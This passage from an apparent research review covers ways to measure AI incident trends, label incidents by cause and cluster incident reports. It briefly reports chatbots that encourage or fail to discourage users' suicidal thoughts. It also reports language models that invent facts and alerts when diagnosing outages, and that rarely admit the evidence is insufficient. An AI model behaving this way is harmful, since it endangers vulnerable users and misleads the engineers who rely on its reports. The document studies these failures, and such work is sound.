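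One reason was a lack of data, since 57% of the months in the full vehicle series had no AIID incidents. More sophisticated statistics cannot extract a reliable trend from so few incidents. The models also lacked the information to distinguish a supervised Tesla from a driverless taxi, or to account for a company's recent launch in a new city.

A person can learn some of this by reading the reports. Abraham and colleagues set aside the Teslas, focused on California and identified three important events: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, Cruise's appearance in June 2022, and the October 2023 accident that preceded Cruise's exit. These events mark changes in how many autonomous cars were on the road. They argue that an expert panel could use this kind of reasoning to judge which phase a risk has reached.

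This is a plausible demonstration but a weak test, because the researchers did the reasoning themselves in a paper that had already presented the DMV results. They did not ask an independent panel to repeat it without seeing those results. Experts who know an industry well may also share its blind spots. For a mechanism that crosses sectors, the panel would need experts in hospitals, banks and recruitment, and they would have to agree on what counts as the same failure.

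The second case, deepfakes, has no reliable check. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody counts how many deepfakes are made, so the researchers estimated exposure from the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake tools. They used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for public attention. After these adjustments, the risk appeared to rise sharply in March 2022, about a year before the surge in recorded incidents.

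The result held across many changes to the model's settings, but every version relied on the same bookmarks. These measure software developers' interest, which may have little to do with how many people use deepfakes for fraud, so the result could still be wrong.

Human judgement also determined the final label. The six-phase rules classified deepfake risk after March 2022 as "endemic and mitigated". Abraham and colleagues changed this to "endemic and unmitigated" because no intervention had been shown to reduce the risk in a lasting way. Their choice seems reasonable, but a reader who saw only the label might think the data had produced it.

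### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues ask whether a specific harm is growing faster or slower than the opportunities for it to occur, which is a narrower question than the state of a whole class of incidents. They write every question in a format they call SORT, "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is the subject at risk, O is the opportunity for harm, R is the risk event to be counted and T is the timeframe.

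A SORT question about the hospital algorithm might be "Among patients the algorithm scores for extra care, how many who are sick enough to need it are turned down each year?" The analyst must then decide whether the exposed group is all patients, all scored patients or only those who needed the care, and each choice could give a different trend.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two periods. The quality of the evidence determines how much confidence to place in the answer:

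| Tier | Method | Example or rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the figure from an authoritative source | Compulsory crash reports |
| 2 | Combine several indirect measures | User numbers multiplied by a rate from a survey |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | Used when no public data support even a rough estimate |
| 4 | Abstain | The experts disagree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100 |

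The less certain of the two estimates sets the confidence in the result. The two trends together then place the harm on one of four trajectories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per unit of exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per unit of exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

If the analyst cannot tell which way either trend is going, the harm is "unclassifiable". To allow for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues repeat the calculation many times with randomly varied estimates and report how much weight each trajectory receives.

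Their main example is Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. A conversation counts as harmful if the chatbot encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them. They estimate that harmful conversations grew by a factor of about 1.7, from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But all conversations about self-harm roughly tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from about 60% to 33%. The classification is therefore "mitigating", with a weight of 59%, compared with 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating".

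Incident counts would have given a very different impression. A search of AIM found 8 matching entries in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and articles about general trends, one individual case remained from 2024 and three from 2025. The AIID had 2 matches in 2024 and 12 in 2025, but two of the 2025 entries described broad patterns and raised the estimated number of harmful conversations to between 10,000 and 110,000.

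The estimates of millions also rely on data from a single company. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that rate to the estimated number of American users of all chatbots. They then multiplied the result by the share of bad responses in OpenAI's tests, which they put at about 60% until July 2025 and 8% by the end of the year.

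Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by a failure rate, so dividing harm by exposure mostly returns that failure rate. The improvement is therefore OpenAI's own test result, weighted by when people used chatbots. Those tests used deliberately challenging conversations, which may go worse than typical ones. Other companies' chatbots may have improved less, and the researchers acknowledge that companion chatbots popular with teenagers could follow a different pattern.

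Their example of autonomous vehicles has firmer evidence. Compulsory federal reports recorded 537 crashes with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the crash rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. This result was also "mitigating", with a weight of 91%. The 2025 mileage is an extrapolation, but only a large overestimate would reverse the conclusion.

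A "mitigating" harm can still be growing in total, for example from 2.4 million bad conversations to four million. A health service planning for next year would care about the total, while someone looking for a new fault in chatbots would care more about the rate.

Mengesha and colleagues say that their method "will not identify emergent harm mechanisms". A SORT question has to specify the risk event in advance, so it cannot reveal one that nobody has thought of. But analysts could use the method after clustering. If a cluster of incidents suggested that hospitals and lenders were using the same misleading proxy, an analyst could write a question for each sector and check whether the problem was growing.

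### The choice of denominator

Without direct data on exposure, analysts may divide incidents by whatever measure of AI use is available. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) built one index of incidents with the most advanced AI models and another of how much those models were used. Incidents grew by about 100% a year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350%, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by more than 80%. The lead author works for a company that specialises in AI insurance.

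The size of the fall depends on which measures are used. The AIID's count of incidents roughly doubled while businesses' spending on access to the models grew 25-fold, so incidents per dollar fell by 91%. But when Trout and colleagues compared OpenAI's content-moderation figures with daily ChatGPT messages, the ratio fell by only 12.5%. That comparison covers a single year, 2024 to 2025, but both of its measures cover the same company.

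Moderation figures rise when a company looks harder for violations. News-based counts may instead be too low. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting is growing as AI failures become routine and attract less coverage. The index can't distinguish this from an improvement in safety, because either would lower the ratio. It also combines lawsuits, banned accounts and reported harms, so it provides no information about any particular mechanism.

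### What to do when no exposure data exist

Many uses of AI have no equivalent of miles driven. The public does not know how many applicants a given hiring tool has rejected or how many benefit claims a model has scored. Analysts can still make some corrections.

Analysts can compare a source with itself over time. If a database captures 5% of incidents in both years and the true number doubles from 200 to 400, its count also doubles, from 10 to 20. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that trends are more trustworthy than totals. However, the comparison shows only that total harm has grown, and it works only if the database captures the same share each year. Analysts can check this by seeing whether unrelated incidents in the same database increased at the same time. If they all did, a change in attention or editing is a likely explanation.

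Analysts can estimate the total number of incidents, including unreported ones, from the overlap between two lists, a method epidemiologists call capture-recapture. Suppose a regulator has 200 complaints about a type of failure and a separate survey finds 100 cases, 50 of which the regulator already knows about. The regulator seems to catch about half of all cases, so the total is probably around 400. This method assumes the lists are independent. The AIID and AIM share many news sources, so they overlap too much and would make the estimate too low. Complaints and news reports would be a better pair, if confidentiality rules allowed anyone to match them.

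When neither method is possible, an analyst can work out how large a difference in reporting would explain the pattern. Suppose recorded chatbot incidents outnumber recorded lending incidents by 20 to 1. If a chatbot incident is 34 times as likely to be recorded, reporting could more than account for the gap, and the records would not be good evidence that chatbots fail more often.

How much correction is needed depends on the claim. To show that a failure mechanism occurs in both healthcare and lending, an analyst needs only one well-documented case in each. To show that it is more common in lending, the analyst needs to know how much each sector uses AI and how likely its failures are to be recorded. Showing that the mechanism is becoming more frequent per use requires the same information for at least two periods.

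Mengesha and colleagues give some practical rules for when to abstain from judging a trend. Their software does not estimate a trend from incident databases if either period has fewer than three full matches. They did not classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, because recorded breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. They also could not say whether wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition were becoming more likely, because there are only a few known cases a year and nobody has a full count of searches by state and local police, who run most of them.

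An analyst who declines to infer a trend from the incidents can still use them. The wrongful arrests may show how officers came to trust a bad match, and the analyst can compare that mechanism with failures in other sectors without claiming to know how common it is.

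## Labelling incidents by cause

To compare failure mechanisms across sectors, an analyst needs a consistent record of what caused each incident. A taxonomy, or fixed set of categories, can provide this. Coders, who may be people or language models, read the reports on an incident and choose the labels that fit. The AIID hosts several taxonomies, but some describe the harm to victims rather than the failure in the system.

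### Taxonomies of harm and taxonomies of cause

Sidhu and colleagues divide the main taxonomies into those that classify the harm and those that classify its cause. The harm taxonomies are the AI Harm Framework, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and MIT's domain taxonomy. The cause taxonomies are MIT's causal taxonomy and Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), which two AIID researchers designed.

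| Taxonomy | Sorts by | Main fields | Who assigns the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET AI Harm Framework | Harm | Tangible or intangible harm, who was harmed, sector, basis of any unequal treatment, how independently the system acted | Two people per incident |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Mostly harm | One of 7 domains and one of 24 subdomains | A language model |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Cause | Entity (human, AI or other), intent (intentional, unintentional or other), timing (before deployment, after it or other) | A language model |
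| GMF | Cause | The system's goal, its technology and its technical failure, each marked "known" or "potential" | People with technical expertise |

According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, CSET recognises an AI harm only if four elements are present: someone or something that experienced a harm, the harm itself, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. Tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, is observable, while intangible harm, such as unequal treatment, usually is not.

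As the Earnest case showed, the type of harm an incident causes is a poor guide to why it happened. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page lists 115 incidents under "unfair discrimination and misrepresentation", but the label does not indicate which of them share a mechanism. Harm labels can narrow the search for shared mechanisms, but completing it requires labelling incidents by cause.

Existing labels capture some information about causes. MIT's domain taxonomy includes "overreliance and unsafe use" and "lack of capability or robustness", which describe how a failure happened. CSET records whether a person could override the system, which may indicate whether staff deferred to it. But MIT's coder must choose a single domain for each incident, so a faulty lending model that discriminates goes under either discrimination or system failure. MIT suggests that future versions could score the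 relevance of every domain instead.

MIT's causal taxonomy classifies incidents by cause, but its categories are so broad that they give little information about mechanisms. Of the 988 incidents with MIT labels on the AIID's website, 958 (97%) are labelled "post-deployment", 699 (71%) have AI as the responsible entity and 560 (57%) are unintentional. A chatbot that invents a legal citation and a car that misreads a road sign could easily receive the same three labels.

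### How GMF handles missing evidence

GMF is the only one of the four with a field for technical causes such as "distributional bias" or "concept drift" (a change in the world that makes a model's training out of date). News reports rarely state these causes, so Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, designed a procedure for inferring them:

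1. The coder identifies the system's goal, such as translation, which the reports nearly always reveal.
2. The coder looks up earlier incidents with the same goal and sees which technologies they involved.
3. Using those incidents, the reports and general technical knowledge, the coder infers the likely technology.
4. The coder then looks up incidents with a similar goal and technology, and infers the likely failure.

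The coder attaches passages from the reports to each label and can add comments explaining the choice. A label marked "known" almost certainly applies, and one marked "potential" probably does. In the first 12% or so of the database that experts labelled, the two marks were about equally common.

Pittaras and McGregor demonstrate the procedure on a case from Israel, where police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. The coders reviewed earlier translation failures, including gender bias in Google Translate, and assigned the causes "distributional bias" and "limited training data". Both causes are plausible, but none of the passages the coders highlighted describes Facebook's training data.

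This procedure could mislead a clustering program. Suppose ten incidents involve translation systems, and only one report mentions limited training data. If the coder gives all ten incidents that cause because the systems share a goal, the program will group them on the evidence of a single report. An analyst can guard against this by checking the attached passages and setting aside labels that the incident's own reports don't support. The "known" mark alone is not enough, because it records the coder's confidence, not the result of an investigation.

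GMF also covers only technical failures. Paeth and colleagues note that this leaves out deepfakes and other cases in which the system worked as designed. It also leaves out working practices, such as staff accepting every output or an agency allowing no appeal.

### Four incidents under every scheme

Four incidents in the AIID show how much the choice of labelling scheme matters. All four involve alleged discrimination, so harm labels should group them together.

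- **Healthcare:** the hospital algorithm that predicted costs.
- **Finance:** in 2019, customers complained that the Apple Card gave some women much lower credit limits than their husbands. New York's financial regulator investigated and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination.
- **Hiring:** Amazon's experimental recruiting tool. Reuters reported in 2018, citing unnamed sources, that the tool had learned from ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and marked down those containing the word "women's".
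- **Government:** the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax office's risk model had used applicants' nationality as an indicator.

The labels in the table come from applying each scheme's published definitions to these accounts, not from the schemes' own coders. GMF lets coders add new labels, so the GMF rows use plain descriptions.

| Field | Hospital algorithm | Apple Card | Amazon's hiring tool | Dutch benefits |
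|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET: sector | Health | Finance | Retail | Public administration |
| CSET: harm | Intangible | Intangible, alleged | Intangible, no identified victim | Tangible and intangible |
| CSET: basis of unequal treatment | Race | Sex | Sex | Nationality |
| CSET: autonomy | Automatic for the highest scores | Unclear | A person decides | A person decides |
| MIT: domain | Discrimination | Discrimination | Discrimination | Discrimination |
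| MIT: subdomain | Unfair discrimination, or unequal performance across groups | Unfair discrimination | Unfair discrimination | Unfair discrimination |
| MIT: entity | AI or human | AI | AI or human | AI or human |
| MIT: intent | Unintentional | Unintentional | Unintentional | Unclear |
| MIT: timing | After deployment | After deployment | Unclear | After deployment |
| GMF: goal | Find patients who need extra care | Set credit limits | Rank applicants | Flag possible fraud |
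| GMF: technology | Regression (potential) | No public evidence | Model trained on résumés (known) | Risk-scoring model (known) |
| GMF: failure | Wrong prediction target (known) | No supported cause | Unrepresentative training data (potential) | Nationality used as an indicator (known) |

MIT's domain label groups all four incidents, including the Apple Card, where the regulator found no unlawful discrimination. CSET's sector label puts each in a different category. It also has no category for hiring, so hiring incidents fall under the employer's industry. CSET's "sex" label groups the Apple Card with Amazon's tool, but it describes who was affected, not how.

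MIT's entity field is hard to apply to three of the four incidents. Under its definitions, a person's choice of poor training data is a human cause, and a decision the system makes is an AI cause. The hospital algorithm fits both, because people chose what it would predict and the system then scored the patients.

No two of the incidents share a GMF failure label. Whether the hospital algorithm and Amazon's tool belong together depends on what Amazon's model learned to predict, which Amazon has not published. If the model predicted whom Amazon had hired before, it used past hiring decisions as a proxy for ability, just as the hospital algorithm used cost as a proxy for illness. A better target might then have fixed both, which would satisfy the same-fix test. If the target was sound but the data contained too few women, the fix would have been different data.

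The Dutch case most closely matches Earnest's scorecard, which is outside this group. Both used an input that disadvantaged a protected group, and in both cases the organisation could have removed it. The lack of a proper appeal was a second cause of the Dutch scandal, as it was with COMPAS, but GMF has no field for it.

The failure label for the Apple Card incident should be blank because nobody has found the cause. A coder who had to choose a label would probably pick "biased data", which would group the incident with others that may not share its cause.

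### How much of the AIID has labels

Accounts of how many incidents have labels seem to conflict, largely because some describe labels displayed on the AIID's website and others describe labels in MIT's own tracker. Sidhu and colleagues write that nobody has applied any of the hosted taxonomies to the whole database. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that had processed the full AIID with MIT's taxonomies.

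| Labels | Incidents labelled | Date |
|---|---|---|
| GMF, on the AIID | 188 | 2024 |
| CSET, on the AIID | 214 | 2024 |
| MIT, on the AIID | 988 | July 2026 |
| MIT, in its own tracker | 1,600 | May 2026 |

Paeth and colleagues reported the GMF and CSET figures when each taxonomy covered roughly a quarter of the database. CSET, which stopped labelling in June 2024, gives a higher total of nearly 300 incidents. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* is the source of the tracker's figure. Anyone who downloads MIT's labels from the AIID will therefore miss many of the newer incidents in the tracker.

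*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) also found that coders fill in the AIID's optional taxonomy fields inconsistently.

The taxonomy with the widest coverage therefore has the least information about mechanisms. The incidents coded in detail also include few from the sectors of most interest here. CSET's charts show 15 incidents in health, 13 in public administration and 7 in finance, compared with 82 in information and communication. Only 20 of the 35 incidents in the first three sectors meet CSET's definition of AI harm. A mechanism could be fairly common in all three sectors and still appear only once or twice in this data.

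### Whether coders agree

If two coders assign different causes to the same incident, a group built from those labels may depend on who did the coding. CSET has two people label each incident independently, then uses peer review and random quality checks. Paeth and colleagues report that clearer definitions and examples reduced disagreement between coders but did not eliminate it, partly because people bring different cultural and personal experiences. They do not report how much disagreement remained.

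In a small pilot published by MIT, two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each read the reports on 10 incidents and labelled them independently. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a final set of labels, which MIT used to test eight language models.

For ordered scales, MIT measured agreement with a score that counts large disagreements more than small ones, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The two reviewers' agreement was 0.31 on the severity of harm, which MIT describes as "fair", and 0.56 on the risk level under the EU AI Act, which it describes as "moderate". Human agreement on severity is therefore a low standard for a model to match.

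Every model easily exceeded the level of human agreement on MIT's causal taxonomy, but this offers limited reassurance because MIT measured agreement as the share of identical answers, with no correction for chance. If two coders each labelled 97% of incidents "post-deployment" at random, they would agree about 94% of the time. The same calculation across all three causal questions, using the proportions on the AIID's website, gives about 67%. The pilot deliberately covered every domain, so its chance level may have been different.

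Comparing a model with the consensus also gives it an advantage over the human baseline. Suppose two reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Both will be right on only 64% of incidents, so they will agree not much more often than that. A model that is also right 80% of the time will match a correct consensus on 80% of incidents, so it will seem better than the reviewers even though it is equally accurate.

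The models did much worse on the EU risk levels, where four of the eight agreed with the consensus less often than chance would predict. MIT then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and propose clearer instructions. With those instructions, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded human agreement on all five taxonomies. But MIT wrote and tested the instructions on the same 10 incidents, so they may work less well on others. MIT plans a larger study with a separate set of incidents for testing.

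The models also differed in how often they repeated their own answers. When MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents, Opus 4.6 was consistent 94% of the time, while Haiku 4.5, the least consistent, was consistent 69% of the time. Consistency is useful for tracking trends, but a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

Mylius's earlier spot-checks of the tracker suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating that differed from a human's by one or two points. These tests show that language models can apply broad categories about as well as a pair of reviewers who often disagreed, but none of them measured whether a model can identify a technical cause.

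### Language models as coders of cause

Language models could label thousands of incidents with detailed causes, which would be too expensive to do by hand. The best evidence on how well they would do comes from cloud computing, where engineers often publish the true cause of an outage after they fix it.

In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed sentences that gave away the cause, showed language models a summary of what remained and asked them what had gone wrong. They then checked 375 of the answers by hand, 125 from each of three models.

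| Result | Answers out of 375 |
|---|---|
| Correct and precise | 7 |
| Correct but missing details | 90 |
| Correct overall but with factual errors | 2 |
| Wrong, with invented facts | 84 |
| Wrong because of faulty reasoning | 73 |
| Declined to answer for lack of evidence | 16 |
| Wrong for other reasons | 103 |

Only 99 answers (26%) were correct. The models seldom flagged the evidence as insufficient, although the researchers had deliberately removed the most important part of it.

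Many wrong answers restated the symptom as the cause. In one case, Google's customers could not attach files to support requests because engineers had changed the settings of a load balancer, which directs traffic between servers. The model blamed a failure in the file upload function, which the incident report already described, and added only that it was "likely due to an issue with the backend service, API, or database".

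Automatic scoring missed these errors. GPT-4.1's answers scored around 80 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to the engineers' explanations, but only 34 of its 125 hand-checked answers were correct. A wrong answer about file uploads uses many of the same words as the right one. A program that compares embeddings (lists of numbers representing a text's content) could make the same mistake and group incidents by symptom, even if it uses only the "cause" field.

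In a second test, models had more evidence but still usually failed to find the cause. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) gave six models the alerts from two cloud systems and access to a map of how their parts were connected. Each failure had one known cause. The best model included the right location and type of fault among its top three guesses in 36% of cases on the simpler system and 9% on the harder one. Random guessing would have managed 6% and 0.4%, so the model made some use of the evidence. But the models often cited alerts that did not exist or blamed the component that showed the symptom instead of the one that caused it. Removing the alerts that recorded calls between services often improved the results, because those alerts were long and distracting.

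These scores probably understate what the best models can do in late 2026. Riddell and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download, and Tran and colleagues checked three models by hand, GPT-4.1 and two downloadable ones. Newer models should make fewer reasoning errors and may be better at declining to answer.

Even a better model cannot recover a fact missing from the reports, and AI incidents are often worse documented than cloud outages. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that offers generic advice because a limit on data requests keeps it from seeing the customer's orders. The customer sees only bad advice, which could equally come from poor training or unclear instructions. Ezell and colleagues say that to tell these causes apart, investigators need logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and details of its tools. Public databases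 seldom have any of these.

The cloud results matter less when a report states the cause, because finding the sentence in which a regulator names a faulty variable is much easier than diagnosing a fault from its symptoms. It makes sense to use language models to extract stated causes and to keep any guesses in a separate field. The model should quote the passage that supports each label and answer "not stated" when no passage does. A person can then check the quotations far faster than they could read every report.

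Researchers could test this on AI incidents that were later investigated. They could give a model only the early news coverage and compare the cause it assigns with the official finding. They would need to choose obscure or recent cases, because the model's training data may include accounts of Robodebt or the hospital algorithm.

### Broad labels, narrow labels and outdated labels

Even with perfect evidence, someone must decide how specific the labels should be. Broad labels can group very different incidents. "Lack of capability or robustness" covers 253 of the 988 incidents with MIT labels on the AIID, and it could include a confused chatbot, a crashed car and a bad medical prediction. Narrow labels leave few incidents in each group. For example, 10 sectors and 20 types of failure would give 200 combinations, more than the 188 incidents that had GMF labels in 2024. Narrow labels also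 give coders more chances to disagree.

Coders can record both a broad and a narrow label, as MIT does with its domains and subdomains. An analyst could then look for groups among the narrow labels and use the broad ones only where there are too few cases. A fault tree, a diagram that safety engineers use, also shows how causes combine. It starts with the harm and branches down into what had to go wrong. For the Dutch scandal, one branch would be the false fraud flag and another would be the lack of an effective appeal. An analyst could match either branch with incidents elsewhere, even if the rest of the tree were different. However, every branch needs evidence, and most public reports contain barely enough for one.

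Labels also become outdated as technology changes. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of technologies designed before transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots, would now put most incidents under "other". GMF already looks somewhat dated. On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the most common "known" technologies are visual object detection, image segmentation and convolutional neural networks, all associated with image analysis. The most common goal is autonomous driving, with 37 incidents, compared with 18 for chatbots.

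GMF's coders can add labels to keep up with new technology. But as with the AIID's system tags, a type of failure will look more recent than it is if nobody adds the new label to older incidents. Language models make it easy to relabel every incident, which Mylius gives as one reason for using them, but changing the model can also change the labels. MIT plans to reclassify the whole AIID with a new model and new instructions, so analysts should compare the old and new labels on the same incidents before drawing conclusions from any trend.

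Labels for causes should stay useful longer if they describe how the parts of a system relate to its purpose rather than the technology it uses. For example, "the system predicted a poor stand-in for the real goal" could apply to a simple formula, the hospital algorithm or a future model, while "convolutional neural network failure" will be of little use to anyone studying chatbots.

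## Grouping reports by similarity

Clustering might reveal a failure mechanism that no taxonomy includes because, unlike labeling, it doesn't require categories that someone has already thought of. Researchers have clustered AI incident reports at least twice, but both times the clearest groups were based on technologies and topics. The way a program measures similarity between reports helps explain this result.

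### Turning text into numbers

Raghupathi, Ren and Kulkarni (2026), in *Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents*, clustered 3,494 records from the OECD monitor, dated January 2014 to October 2024. They followed a fairly standard procedure, joining each record's title, summary and listed concepts into one text, then converting it to lower case, removing web addresses and common words, and reducing related words to one form, so that "discriminating" and "discriminatory" both became "discriminate".

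Cleaning the text stops trivial differences from affecting the result, but it can also delete evidence. Many standard lists of common words to remove include "not". Removing it turns "the hospital had not tested the tool" into "the hospital had tested the tool".

The program then turns each text into a list of numbers. Raghupathi and colleagues used TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight if it is frequent in one text and rare in the others:

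weight = (times the word appears in the text) × log(number of texts ÷ number of texts containing the word)

In a collection of 1,000 reports, a word that appears in all of them gets a weight of zero, because log(1) is zero. A word that appears once in a report and in only 10 reports overall gets a weight of log(100), or 2 in base 10. Two reports therefore count as similar if they share unusual words. Raghupathi and colleagues ignored words found in fewer than 10 records, which left about 3,000 words. This removes typing errors, but it would also remove a technical term that appears in only a few well-informed reports.

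The main alternative to TF-IDF is an embedding, a list of numbers from a neural network trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. An embedding can capture the relation between "car" and "vehicle", while TF-IDF treats them as separate words. However, nobody can easily tell which numbers in an embedding reflect an incident's setting and which reflect its cause.

Programs usually compare two lists of numbers, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

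cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers in a and b and adding the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a drawn as an arrow. The score is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Dividing by the lengths allows a long court ruling to match a short news story.

### Forming and scoring the groups

K-means is the most common way to form groups. The analyst chooses a number of groups, k, and the program places k centres among the records. It assigns each record to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its records, and repeats until little changes. This makes the following total as small as it can, although the program may settle for a solution that is not the best one:

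total = sum over all records of ‖x − μ‖²

where x is a record and μ is the centre of its group. K-means puts every record in a group, even one that resembles nothing else. The choice of k also matters a great deal, since a small k forces unrelated incidents together and a large one splits up related ones.

Density-based clustering groups records where many lie close together and leaves out the rest as outliers. The analyst usually sets a minimum group size but does not choose the number of groups. Raghupathi and colleagues set the minimum at 15 records, so a mechanism that had caused only ten recorded incidents could not have formed its own group. This is a serious drawback for early warning.

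Analysts often use the silhouette score to choose between groupings. For each record i:

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) ÷ max{a(i), b(i)}

Here a(i) is the record's average distance from the others in its group, and b(i) is its average distance from the records in the nearest other group. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1. A score near 1 means the record is much closer to its own group than to any other, a score near zero means it is about equally close to two groups, and a negative score means it is closer to another group. The silhouette measures how well separated the groups are, regardless of what the records in each group have in common.

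Another approach is to use topic models, which describe each report as a mixture of topics, such as 60% facial recognition and 40% policing. Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA) treats each topic as a set of words with different probabilities. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) produces similar mixtures by splitting the table of word weights into two smaller tables, one linking reports to topics and the other linking topics to words. Mixtures seem well suited to incidents with several causes, but the topics still come from words that tend to appear together.

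### What the Fordham study found

Raghupathi and colleagues tried four methods on the same records.

| Method | Groups | Share of records in the largest group | Records left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 3 | 80.4% | None |
| Density-based clustering | 25 | 10.4% | 10.8% |
| LDA | 15 | 29.6% | None |
| NMF | 15 | 11.9% | None |

Raghupathi and colleagues ran k-means with every k from 2 to 10 and chose 3 because its silhouette score was a local peak. This produced one group about self-driving cars (205 records), one about facial recognition and surveillance (481), and a catch-all containing the other 2,808. The catch-all's most characteristic words included Google, Facebook, Amazon, Apple, Twitter and Microsoft. The silhouette score was only 0.078, which means a typical record was about 8% closer to its own group than to the nearest other group.

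The density-based method gave much more detail. It separated incidents involving the company Clearview AI from other facial recognition cases, and child safety on YouTube from other content moderation cases. Its largest groups included facial recognition, Facebook and social media, ChatGPT, self-driving cars and deepfake pornography. The group closest to describing a mechanism contained 255 records about AI bias. But "bias" describes a result that several mechanisms can produce, as the hospital algorithm and the Dutch benefits scandal show.

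The study treats agreement between the four methods as evidence that the categories are robust. K-means, for example, agreed with the others on 84% to 91% of records, but matching every topic to the catch-all group could already produce 80.4% agreement. The 84% to 89% agreement on self-driving cars is more convincing. However, all four methods used the words in the same records, and few other incidents involve the words "Tesla", "autopilot" and "crash". The agreement shows that these incidents have a distinctive vocabulary, but they could still have many different causes.

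Raghupathi and colleagues conclude that their results support sector-specific rules, such as simulation tests for self-driving cars, accuracy standards for facial recognition and audit trails for hiring algorithms. The clusters are weak evidence for these rules, though the rules may well be sensible. A method that groups reports by vocabulary will tend to separate technologies and sectors whether or not their failures share causes. Hiring was also not among the six themes that the study identified as consistent across methods.

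Some of the study's figures also conflict. It reports a 4.6-fold rise in incidents after ChatGPT's release, from 12.0 to 95.9 a month, but those rates differ by a factor of eight. Its yearly totals include 1,770 incidents before 2022, yet elsewhere it counts only 1,288 before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. If incidents in 2022 came at a steady rate, the yearly totals imply a rise from about 22 to 50 a month, or a little over twofold. The clusters do not depend on these figures, but anyone citing the trend should check it against the original data.

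### Other attempts

In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (2024), George Washington University students Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian found similar groups in the AIID. They applied embeddings, a topic model and density-based clustering to reports from 1996 to 2024. Self-driving cars formed the most prominent cluster up to 2022. Robots, deepfakes and social media moderation were also prominent at various times, and reports on ChatGPT surged in 2023.

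One region of their map contained many reports of algorithmic bias in education, law and healthcare. This is the nearest either study came to a group that crosses sectors. However, Chen and colleagues found it by looking at a two-dimensional picture and did not check whether the incidents had the same cause. They also mapped reports instead of incidents, so heavily covered incidents counted many times.

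Similarity works much better for matching accounts of a single event. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) trained embedding models on three-quarters of a dataset of 3,805 AIID reports on 815 incidents. Each model then ranked the incidents by cosine similarity to reports it had not seen. The best model placed the correct incident in its top three for 98.2% of reports, or 77.2% when given only the titles. BM25, a widely used keyword search method, reached 58.4% with the full text.

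This result could help the AIID's editors, but it does not show that embeddings can find shared mechanisms. Two articles about the same warehouse accident name the same company, town and machine. Those details make the articles easy to match, but someone looking for shared mechanisms has to ignore them. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overlook causes that the reports don't state.

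Other projects group news in the same way. Allmendinger and colleagues, who compared incidents with company filings, first looked for records with similar wording dated within 45 days of each other, then used a language model to judge which ones described the same incident. The date limit suits that purpose, but a search for shared mechanisms would have to drop it, since failures with the same cause can be reported years apart.

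### Why raw text groups by setting

A toy example shows how the setting can outweigh the mechanism when reports are grouped by similarity. Suppose there are four reports, two about hospitals and two about lenders. In each sector, one system predicted the wrong target and the other failed because nobody tested it on local data. In this example, the setting accounts for 0.8 of the similarity between two reports and the mechanism for 0.2. These weights are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for AI incidents.

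| Pair of reports | Same sector? | Same mechanism? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, wrong target; hospital, no local testing | Yes | No | 0.8 |
| Lender, wrong target; lender, no local testing | Yes | No | 0.8 |
| Hospital, wrong target; lender, wrong target | No | Yes | 0.2 |
| Hospital, no local testing; lender, no local testing | No | Yes | 0.2 |
| Hospital, wrong target; lender, no local testing | No | No | 0 |
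| Hospital, no local testing; lender, wrong target | No | No | 0 |

If k-means divides these reports into two groups, it will put the hospitals in one and the lenders in the other. With every arrow scaled to a length of 1, the total that k-means is designed to minimise is 0.4 for this grouping and 1.6 for a grouping by mechanism.

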